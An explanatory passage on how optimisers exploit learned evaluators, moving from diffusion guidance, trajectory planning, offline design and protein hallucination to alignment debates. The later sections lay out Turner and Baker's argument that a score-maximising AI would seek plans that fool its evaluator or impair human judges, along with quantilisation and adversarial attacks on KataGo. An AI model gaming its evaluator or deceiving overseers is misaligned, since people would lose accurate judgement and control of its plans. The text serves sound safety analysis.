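The diffusion model supplies the first term, as the denoising autoencoder did in the previous section. The second term is the classifier's input gradient. At each step the diffusion model proposes a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly cleaner image, and guidance moves the mean to

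μ + sΣ∇log p(y | x),

where s is the guidance scale. The classifier has to judge half-finished images, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained it on images with the same kinds of noise.

Multiplying the gradient by s is equivalent to raising p(y | x) to the power s. The samples therefore come approximately from p(x)·p(y | x)ˢ, and s has the same effect as 1/w. If the classifier gives two equally typical images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the sampler is 1.5 times as likely to produce the first as the second when s = 1, and about 58 times as likely when s = 10.

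Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect on ImageNet using precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | Model trained without labels: precision, recall | Model trained with labels: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.63 |
| s = 1 | 0.56, 0.65 | 0.82, 0.52 |
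| s = 10 | 0.76, 0.44 | 0.88, 0.32 |

Bayes' rule corresponds to s = 1. At that scale, however, the classifier gave images from the model trained without labels about a 50% chance of belonging to the chosen class, and the images didn't look like that class. At s = 10 the probability rose to nearly 100% and images generated for the corgi class looked like corgis, but the images covered much less of the variety of real photographs. For the model trained with labels, a combined measure of quality and variety was better at s = 1 than without guidance or at s = 10.

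Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), however, points out that following a classifier's gradient can be interpreted as an adversarial attack on the classifier, and raises the possibility that this helps guided models score well on quality measures that are themselves computed with a classifier. Its alternative is to train one diffusion model with labels and one without, and mix their estimates. By the formula above, the difference between the two estimates is ∇log p(y | x), so no separate classifier is needed. Another solution is to make the classifier harder to fool. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used an adversarially trained classifier, and human raters clearly preferred the resulting images to those from ordinary guidance.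 This fits the earlier finding that the gradients of such classifiers change an image in ways that people recognise.

### Planning by denoising whole trajectories

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied guidance to plans. Its planner, Diffuser, is a diffusion model trained on recorded trajectories, and it has no separate world model to exploit. Diffuser treats each trajectory as a table in which each column holds the state and action at one time step. A second network, J, learns to predict the total reward of a noisy trajectory.

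1. Observe the current state and fill the whole table with random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model propose a mean μ and a variance Σ for a slightly less noisy table.
3. Move the mean to μ + αΣ∇J(μ), where α is the guidance scale, and draw the next table from around it.
4. Overwrite the first state with the real current state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, carry out the first action, and start again.

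The planner can aim for a particular goal without a reward network. It overwrites the first state with the current state and the last state with the goal, and the diffusion model fills in a path between them, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph.

On three simulated mazes that give a reward only at the goal, Diffuser scored between 114 and 123, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. MPPI, a sampling planner similar to CEM, scored between 5 and 33 even though it had the true dynamics of the maze. Because MPPI had no model errors to exploit, this comparison shows that Diffuser searches better over hundreds of steps, but not whether its plans exploit model errors less. Janner and colleagues also tried Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside MPPI, where it did no better than random, so its advantage comes from sampling whole plans and not from unusually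 accurate predictions.

A single Diffuser model also handled three block-stacking tasks with different goals. Its average score was 54 out of 100, while the better of two earlier methods averaged 8.

In the locomotion tests, the prior sometimes kept Diffuser from improving much on the recorded behaviour. Diffuser averaged 77.5 over nine sets of recordings, close to the best method's 78.9 and well above the 42.1 of MOPO, which uses the ensemble penalty from the previous section. But on Half-cheetah recordings from a mediocre controller, Diffuser scored 42.8, while simply imitating the recordings scored 42.6. On a more varied set of Half-cheetah recordings, it scored 37.7, against 36.6 for imitation and 53.1 for MOPO. Guidance had hardly moved the plans away from what the recordings already contained, although MOPO's score on the varied set shows that better behaviour was possible there.

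On similarly varied recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot, Diffuser scored 93.6 and imitation scored 18.1. This is probably because the prior applies mostly to short stretches of a plan. Each denoising step compares only neighbouring time steps, so the model can join familiar pieces in a new order. When Janner and colleagues trained it only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped paths by switching from one straight path to another where they crossed. If good pieces are scattered through the recordings, a planner that uses only familiar movements can still do much better than any single recording, but it can't find a faster gait that needs movements nobody recorded.

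Denoising is also slow. Janner and colleagues sped it up by adding some noise to the previous plan and denoising the result, instead of starting from pure noise. On a simulated walking task, plans made this way with a tenth of the usual denoising steps were nearly as good.

### Designing an object from old records

Suppose an engineer has records of 25,000 robot bodies and how fast each one ran, and wants a faster body without building any more along the way. This is planning with a single action, the choice of design. A network trained on the records predicts how fast a design will run, but the engineer learns its true speed only at the end, so replanning can't correct the network's errors. This problem is usually called offline model-based optimisation.

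Even an unbiased network tends to overestimate the designs that an optimiser selects. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design aircraft wings, writes the predicted score of design i as yᵢ + εᵢ, where yᵢ is the real score and the error εᵢ averages zero over randomly chosen designs. The optimiser selects designs with high predictions, so it tends to select ones with large positive errors. If a hundred designs are equally good and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the design with the highest prediction is on average about 2.5 worse than predicted. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. In WingBench the errors are also largest away from the data, where optimisation leads.

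Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, showed that gradient ascent on a network's predictions can make designs worse. In one task, a design consists of 60 numbers that set the size, position and orientation of the limbs of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a network on recorded designs, took the 128 best of them, and changed each with 200 steps of gradient ascent on the predicted score. Then they ran the results in a simulator. The best recorded design scored 0.565, and the best of the 128 optimised designs scored 0.293.

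### Lowering the score of designs that fool the network

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, dealt with this without a generative model. During training, they repeatedly take a recorded design x, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network f to get a design x_T, and train the network to minimise

½E[(f(x) − y)²] + α(E[f(x_T)] − E[f(x)]).

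The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second lowers the predictions for designs that the optimiser would reach and raises those for recorded designs. In the one-number example, 50 steps of 0.05 from x = 1 lead to x = 3.5, where the network predicts 3.5. Unless records near x = 3.5 prevent this, training lowers that prediction whether the real score there is 0.5 (if the peak is at 2) or 3.5 (if the peak is at 4).

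Conservative training resembles adversarial training, but it doesn't teach the network to ignore small differences between inputs, which was adversarial training's drawback for world models. It only treats a design as worse until the data show otherwise. For D'Kitty, another four-legged robot in Design-Bench, a small change in the orientation of one leg can ruin a good design.

If α is too small, the network still overrates designs far from the data, and if it is too large, the optimiser never moves away from the recorded designs. The right value depends on the scale of the scores, so the training procedure adjusts α automatically to keep the average prediction for the x_T designs from exceeding the average for recorded ones by more than a fixed margin. The final optimisation takes 50 steps, as in training, so it stays in the region where training corrected the predictions. If α is large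 enough and some assumptions about the network hold, the average prediction for the designs reached is provably no higher than their average real score.

Plain gradient ascent can also do well if stopped at the right step, but further steps soon make the designs worse. Finding the right step requires testing designs, but the choice of step matters much less with the conservative model.

Design-Bench compares the methods on several tasks. These are the scores of the best of 128 candidates, averaged over eight runs:

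| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Hopper | Superconductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recorded design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 1.0 | 0.400 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.293 | 0.874 | 1.035 | 0.518 |
| Gradient ascent on the lowest of five predictions | 0.479 | 0.889 | 1.391 | 0.506 |
| CbAS | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.141 | 0.503 |
| Conservative model | 0.944 | 0.949 | 2.056 | 0.439 |

CbAS samples designs from a generative model and gradually shifts that model towards designs with high predicted scores. It works well on Ant but fails badly on Hopper, where a design is the 5,126 weights of a controller and there are only 3,200 examples to learn from. The generative model serves as a prior, but it is also learned, and a poor one can do more harm than using no prior.

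The conservative model is best on the three robot tasks in this table but worst of the four methods on Superconductor, where the aim is to find a chemical formula with a high critical temperature. This may be because it favours designs close to the data, while *Design-Bench* notes that the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data. But nobody made these materials to test them. The "real" score on this task comes from another learned model, a random forest, and the designs from gradient ascent may owe their scores partly to its errors. The robot results are more trustworthy because they come from a simulator.

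### Accuracy where the optimiser goes

Better average accuracy would not necessarily solve the problem. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that some families of functions are easy to learn, and easy to optimise with queries, but impossible to optimise well from existing records alone. One family consists of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A network can predict almost all of their values accurately from a reasonable number of samples, yet no method can guarantee a result much closer than ½ to the minimum, because the samples miss the small part of the function that determines where the minimum is.

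What matters is accuracy along the path that the optimiser takes. For gradient descent on a convex function, Qian and colleagues prove that if the learned gradient is never wrong by more than ζ on that path, the result is within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the minimum, where G is the steepest slope, D is the width of the search space and T is the number of steps. With G = D = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.11 after 10,000. Further steps can't bring it below 0.1, because the error in the gradient remains.

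Nobody knows the path before training the network, so their method, UGTL, builds substitute paths from the records. Each path starts from a poor design and moves through nearby ones whose scores are not much below the best so far. It prefers moves along the gradient of an ensemble of networks, but less strongly where the networks disagree. A diffusion model then learns to generate whole paths, as Diffuser does with trajectories, and produces new ones that end in high scores. On five Design-Bench tasks, UGTL had an average rank of 3.1, the best of 25 methods. Ranks don't measure how much better its designs were, and Qian and colleagues say that the theorem motivated the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

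Other methods correct a design after optimising it. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes one such method, DEMO, which first improves designs with a learned score and then uses a diffusion model to move them back towards the data.

### Protein hallucination

Protein design gives a harder test than any of these benchmarks, because laboratories make the designed proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape determined by their order. Networks such as trRosetta and AlphaFold2 predict the shape from the sequence. Anishchenko and colleagues (2021) instead used trRosetta to find new sequences, a method they called hallucination. Deep Dream inspired this method, according to the review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*.

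The search starts from a random sequence, for which trRosetta predicts only a blurred map of which amino acids lie close together. It then changes the sequence at random, predicts the map again, and tends to keep changes that make the map sharper. After many rounds, the network confidently predicts a definite shape. As in Deep Dream, faint patterns that the network already detects become strong ones, although this search uses random mutations instead of gradients.

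The objective has no separate term for typical sequences. It relies on the network being confident only about sequences that fold, and this can fail. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides*, which also calls the technique activation maximisation, warns that it may produce adversarial protein sequences. Staying near a known protein family can limit this risk. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* started from 2,000 natural proteins of one family and added an objective term that rewards the family's overall shape.

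Anishchenko and colleagues had 129 hallucinated proteins made, and 62 were soluble. Solubility doesn't prove a protein has the intended shape, but the crystal structures they obtained were close to the predictions. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, designed proteins made of several identical chains. They determined crystal structures for seven designs, and the typical distance between the predicted and real atom positions was 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. All seven differed considerably from previously known structures. A network's predictions can therefore be accurate well outside the examples it learned from, at least for the designs that formed crystals.

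### BindCraft and the second opinion

BindCraft (2025) uses gradients to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, it starts with a random sequence for the binder, and a version of AlphaFold2 trained on groups of proteins predicts how the binder and the target fit together. BindCraft keeps this network frozen, as is usual in input optimisation, and backpropagates through its confidence measures to work out how to change the sequence.

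*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* lists several checks that BindCraft makes during or after the optimisation. BindCraft uses five versions of the AlphaFold2 network, so that a sequence can't succeed by exploiting the quirks of one. Another network, SolubleMPNN, redesigns the parts of the binder that don't touch the target. A version of AlphaFold2 for single proteins and the modelling program PyRosetta then filter the results.

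BindCraft's developers report that between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target. These percentages cover only designs that had passed the filters, so they don't measure how often the optimisation produces a false success. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, other researchers used the program unchanged to design short peptides, which it was not built for. They obtained strong binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on the protein WDR5, but detected no binding for the immune target PD-1/PD-L1.

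A second model is a better filter for optimised designs when it shares fewer of the first model's errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 optimised designs would work, and that the filter accepts 80 of these. If it also accepts 10% of the 900 bad designs, the laboratory receives 170 designs, of which 47% work. If it shares most of the first model's errors and accepts 60% of the bad designs, the laboratory receives 620, of which only 13% work. The single-protein version of AlphaFold2 probably shares some errors with the version that BindCraft optimises against. PyRosetta should share fewer, because it calculates energies from the positions of atoms. If the optimiser also followed the filter's gradient, the filter would lose most of its value as a check.

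A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret by itself. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, 21,021 of about 28,000 hallucinated proteins passed checks with Rosetta, AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold. An older method for a simpler problem had an acceptance rate of 0.39%. The newer method may produce far better proteins, or its designs may pass because the checks give similar results to the network that produced them.

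Filters, like priors, can exclude good designs. In the example, the second model rejects 20 designs that would have worked, and the most unusual working designs are probably the most likely to be rejected. A laboratory that makes only the accepted designs will never discover these mistakes, so it is worth making a few of the rejected ones too.

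## Whether stronger planning must exploit its evaluator

A laboratory can check a protein design by making it, but people have to choose most plans before anyone has carried them out. They therefore rely on an evaluator, a learned or human function that scores plans in advance. In 2022 Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, who write about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), argued that an agent whose only aim is a high score will search for plans that fool its evaluator. They think this problem gets worse as the agent gets better at searching.

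### The argument

Their example is an AI meant to make diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the evaluator, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The argument has five steps.

1. The actor aims only at the highest possible score.
2. Any evaluator that people can build overrates some plans.
3. A plan can be any long sequence of actions, so the possible plans include some that the evaluator overrates enormously.
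4. Those plans score higher than every honest plan for making diamonds.
5. An actor that searches well enough finds them and chooses them.

Turner and Baker illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard, and in the other he cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. At first the two boys behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates any plan that involves the teacher a little too highly. The second boy gradually learns to spend less time working and more time near the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find a strange sequence of words and gestures that she would rate at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

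They think that improving the evaluator only changes which errors the actor can exploit. A panel of people could spend 5,000 years considering each plan, but some plan might contain actions that impair the panel's judgement. A world model could predict the state of the world in a hundred years and a formula could count the diamonds in it, but the actor would favour plans for which the prediction or the formula is wrong. If the evaluator used a learned, human-like concept of a diamond, the actor would look for objects that activate this concept more strongly than diamonds do, much as a feature visualisation activates a unit more strongly than any photograph. They expect the same trouble with simpler goals, such as planting flowers or moving one strawberry.

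A planner can exploit its evaluator without tampering with it. Tampering would mean, for example, breaking into the computer that runs the evaluator and changing the stored score. Turner and Baker's evaluator could be a function that no computer runs, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. The planner exploits the function by finding a plan that it rates wrongly, just as an adversarial image gets a wrong label from a classifier whose weights nobody has changed. Better computer security would therefore prevent tampering but would not fix this problem.

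They also exclude the ordinary use of scores in training. A reward during training changes an agent's weights, but the trained agent need not aim at rewards. The argument also does not cover an evaluator that gives 1 to a single plan written out in advance and 0 to everything else. That evaluator is safe only because somebody already knew what to do when writing the plan.

### The optimiser's curse

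Turner and Baker describe the problem as an extreme case of the optimiser's curse, which the previous section introduced for designs. The name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions. Its simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives, each worth exactly zero, and estimates with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the average disappointment because the true value is zero.

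The disappointment grows with the number of alternatives, to about 1.5 for 10 and 3.2 for 1,000. But every alternative in that example was equally good, so the choice between them made no difference. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, which still holds in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of some wrongly simulated figures. If one alternative is far better than the rest, it usually has the highest estimate despite the errors.

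Now suppose that the true values also follow a normal distribution with mean 0. If their variance is τ² and the variance of the errors is σ², the expected true value v of a plan with score s is

E[v | s] = s·τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When the two variances are equal, a plan's true value is on average half its score. The best of 1,000 plans then scores about 4.6 on average and is worth about 2.3, while the best of 10 scores about 2.2 and is worth about 1.1. The larger search leads to more disappointment but also to a better plan. The curse by itself therefore supports the claim that a chosen plan will be worse than it looks, but not that more search makes the outcome worse.

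That stronger conclusion requires some errors to be much larger than the normal distribution allows. Suppose one plan in a thousand triggers an error in the evaluator that adds between a hundred and a million to the plan's score, regardless of its real value. If the candidates include any such plan, the planner picks one, and on average it is worth no more than a plan picked at random. The last column of the table adds these rare errors to the case where half of the score is real.

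| Candidates | Score of the winner, all plans equally good | Score of the winner, true values vary | Its real value | Its real value with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With rare large errors, more search improves the chosen plan up to a point and then erases the whole gain. The same happens with any heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose very large values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. If a score is 1,000 and true values practically never exceed 5, the score must be almost all error. Researchers call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Conversely, if a few plans really are a thousand times better than the rest and the errors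 are mild, the winner's score is almost entirely true value.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each score with a formula like the one above before choosing. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a less noticed paper from 2007 also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of the true values from all the alternatives together. When every error has the same variance, the correction shrinks every score by the same factor, so the same plan still wins but with a more accurate forecast. The correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, if τ² = 1, a plan with a score of 3 and an error variance of 0.25 has a corrected score of 2.4, while a plan with a score of 4 and an error variance of 3 has a corrected score of 1, so the first plan is the better choice.

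Turner and Baker object that the correction needs accurate variances. If somebody wrongly believes that the second plan's error variance is also 0.25, its corrected score becomes 3.2 and it wins. A search through billions of plans is likely to find some whose variance has been underestimated in this way.

The table also understates what a gradient can do. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 150,528 input values, one gradient step matched the sign of every weight. A random pattern of signs has a 1 in 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ chance of doing so, or about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. An optimiser that follows the evaluator's gradient can therefore find, in a few steps, errors too rare to be found by any feasible amount of random sampling.

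### What the experiments on planners test

The experiments with world models and designs support the second and third steps of the argument, that learned functions overrate some inputs and that ordinary search finds them. The gap between predicted and real loss grew during gradient-based planning, and gradient ascent on a learned score produced designs for the four-legged robot Ant that were worse than the best recorded one.

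They give less support to the idea that more search always makes plans worse. In H-JEPA's maze tests, the real error fell during the first ten gradient steps and rose only slightly over the next eighty, so the final plan was overrated but still better than the first. CEM, which compares thousands of plans, hardly widened the gap on PointMaze. Hallucinated proteins came out close to their predicted shapes even though they differed considerably from known proteins. Retraining the world model also changed the results a great deal. These results look more like the mild and intermediate parts of the table than its bottom right corner, though these searches were all far weaker than the one Turner and Baker have in mind.

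The planning experiments also have a best possible score, which Turner and Baker's argument lacks. A planner that minimises the distance to a goal can't do better than zero. If a plan reaches the goal in the model without exploiting the model's errors, a plan that does exploit them can at best tie with it. An AI that has to make as many diamonds as possible has no such limit, so a plan that exploits a big enough error can beat every plan that doesn't. Turner and Baker consider capping the score at 1 and accept that some good plans might then receive the maximum, but they expect that many bad plans would too.

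The experiments have no bearing on the first step, which is about what a trained agent aims at. Gradient-based planners maximise an objective because programmers wrote a loop that does this, so they cannot show whether training a more general agent would make it want high scores or diamonds. The experiments also provide little evidence about human judges. In most of the tests, the goal was a known state, the errors were in predicting how to reach it, and a simulator showed what really happened. No simulator can supply the real loss for a plan that people must judge by its effects over decades.

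### The argument about faces

A dispute over pictures of faces concerns the third and fourth steps. It began when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed that human values are fragile, so an AI whose version of them left out one part might bring about a worthless future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a picture without a nose no longer looks like a normal face. Yet image generators learn from examples to produce convincing faces with noses, so a network might learn human values just as well.

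Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's concerns, answered that he would take notice when the image a network scored as most face-like looked human. He meant that a network may produce typical faces well and still give its highest "face" score to something monstrous.

A commenter who defended Grace pointed out that Deep Dream worked the way Soares described, by raising a network's response as far as possible, whereas diffusion models draw samples from the distribution of realistic images. Making diffusion models larger or running them for longer gives better faces rather than stranger ones. Another commenter observed that "most face-like" could also mean the most probable face according to a generator. For a generative adversarial network, this is roughly the face produced by setting all the latent numbers to zero, which is a normal human face.

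Those on Soares's side replied that this changes the task. An author who wants an excellent essay needs to recognise quality reliably, even in essays unlike any that exist. The author doesn't want the most probable essay, which one of those replying said is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated. A planner needs the same ability to recognise quality, because people want its plans to turn out well and care much less about whether they are typical.

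Grace's defender accepted that quality matters but denied that anyone has to maximise it alone. A network that only recognises good essays doesn't contain enough information to write one, just as the image that a classifier scores highest is rarely a good picture. The sensible procedure combines a model of essays in general with a model that scores quality, and samples from the good essays. Planning could likewise combine a generative model of plans with a guide towards the better ones.

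A commenter countered that the generative model keeps results realistic by giving up some quality. Faces are a favourable case because ordinary photographs are full of them. The commenter predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would make poor, nightmarish faces even with a face classifier to guide it. They argued that most good futures would seem strange to people today, so a planner that must stay close to what people have done before could not reach them. Grace's defender thought that retraining the planner on its own results would gradually extend what counts as familiar.

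Each side is right about a different function. Grace's example shows that a network can learn the distribution of a complicated thing without leaving out an essential part, and Soares's objection does not refute this. But a planner that maximises a score needs the score to be right at its maximum, and good samples are not evidence that it is. The earlier sections favour Soares on ordinary classifiers, whose highest-scoring images look like noise unless a prior prevents it. Adversarially trained classifiers partly answer his challenge, since Santurkar and colleagues obtained recognisable objects by raising the classifiers' scores. However, they used PGD with a limited budget, so these were not the highest-scoring images.

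The diffusion planner Diffuser joined familiar pieces of movement into plans for Hopper that were much better than the recordings, which counts against the idea that staying typical rules out improvement. On Half-cheetah, it barely improved on the recordings, although a better method improved on them more. This is the limit that Soares's side predicted.

### Agents that do not maximise a score

Turner and Baker conclude that people should stop designing agents of this kind. They propose agents that care about the goal itself, like the boy who wants to work hard. Such an agent still compares plans and may score them. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not trying to find whatever plan would get the highest rating.

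Turner later described in detail how the hard-working boy might think. At school his friends start to talk about a video game. He predicts that he will daydream about it during mathematics, and because he wants to learn, he finds an excuse to walk away. He never looks for the plan that he would rate highest. He would have no reason to look for flaws in his own idea of hard work, since finding one would not help him learn. Turner admits that somebody else could still fool the boy, but the boy isn't trying to fool himself.

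Critics doubt that the distinction holds in a real agent. If an agent chooses actions with a world model, a search and a learned value network, the search looks for actions that the value network rates highly, whatever the agent is said to care about. Suppose the value network's concept of a diamond is slightly wrong and also covers some cheaper material. During training, people notice when the agent makes the cheaper material and correct the value network. The agent may still keep its habit of trying odd shortcuts, and in a new environment this habit can lead it to a flaw that training never exposed.

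One defender of the proposal replied that an agent's habits compete for influence. Training keeps rewarding the habits that lead to diamonds, while shortcuts are no longer rewarded once people have corrected the network, so the shortcuts should lose influence. A capable agent would also choose what to think about, and could avoid lines of thought that it expects to mislead it. This is plausible, but it depends on how training shapes an agent's habits of thought, and the case for it so far is speculative, with no experiment to support it.

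### Quantilisation

A quantiliser keeps the evaluator but limits the search. It draws plans from a base distribution, such as the plans people would ordinarily make, ranks them by the evaluator's score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If a fraction ε of plans in the base distribution would do harm, the chance of choosing a harmful one is at most ε/q, however badly the evaluator overrates them.

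In the example with rare large errors, one plan in a thousand fools the evaluator. A quantiliser would do as follows:

| Top fraction q | Chance of a plan that fools the evaluator | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Of these fractions, the top 1% has the highest average, but only if a plan that fools the evaluator has a value of 0. If its value is −100, the average falls to 0.2 for the top 10% and to about −8.3 for the top 1%.

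Turner and Baker ask where the base distribution and the threshold would come from. If the plans are random sequences of actions, hardly any would make diamonds, and those that score well might do so for bad reasons. If they are plans that people have made before, the quantiliser is again limited to fairly typical plans. It can find a plan as good as the best in a thousand ordinary ones, but it is unlikely to find one that ordinary people would produce once in a trillion attempts unless q is so small that the guarantee means little. The right q also depends on ε, which is hard to estimate for harmful plans that nobody has recognised yet.

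### Sampling from good plans

Grace's defender preferred to learn what good plans look like and sample from them. Pure imitation is the safest version of this approach. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares ways of training a main AI system using a helper system. It rates the main system's incentive to exploit the helper as high when the helper supplies the reward, and low when the main system only has to match recorded examples. Imitation usually causes nothing worse than overfitting, but it reaches its limit at about human performance.

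Guidance from an evaluator can raise that limit, but it brings back part of the problem. The previous section described sampling with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(J(x)/w), where J is the learned score and w is the weight on staying typical. Unlike quantilisation, this puts no cap on how much more likely a plan can become. With w = 1, a false bonus of 100 multiplies a plan's probability by e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, which outweighs a rarity of one in a thousand. Staying close to the data this way protects against moderate errors but not heavy-tailed ones.

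FAR.AI's essay also considers a way to go beyond imitation without a score to maximise. In imitative iterated distillation and amplification, a model that learned from human examples answers harder questions by asking copies of itself simpler ones, and a new model learns to imitate the result. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that its copies would answer badly, which steers the search away from weak points. But if one copy receives a misleading question, its bad answer can spread to all the answers that depend on it.

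### More robust evaluators

The remaining option is to keep maximising and build an evaluator that withstands it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence. Turner and Baker argue that judging a plan is no longer easier than inventing one when the actor knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to mislead it. They are responding to the view that the evaluator should stay ahead as both improve, because people often assume that judging is easier.

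*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* supports them with evidence from Go. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that combines a network for judging positions with a search through future moves. Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked at 10 million search visits, far more than superhuman play requires. Go should be a hard case for an attacker, because the program is built to beat opponents.

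Human correction can help if it is fast enough. When people keep retraining an evaluator on the plans that fooled it, they remove flaws as the actor finds them. Agrawal and colleagues similarly corrected a world model with the results of its own plans. FAR.AI's essay warns that the actor may find new flaws faster than people can label them, or may learn to fool the people as well.

However, an evaluator only has to be accurate enough on the plans that a particular search can reach, and adversarially trained world models achieved something close to that in small simulations. FAR.AI's essay counts adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller exploits remain, such as tricking an AI into paying 10% too much in a trade. Even by this lower standard, its subjective estimates from 2023 were 20% for a solution before AI transforms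 society, 45% for a later solution and 35% for none. The essay expresses more hope for designing training schemes that tolerate a flawed evaluator than for removing the flaws.
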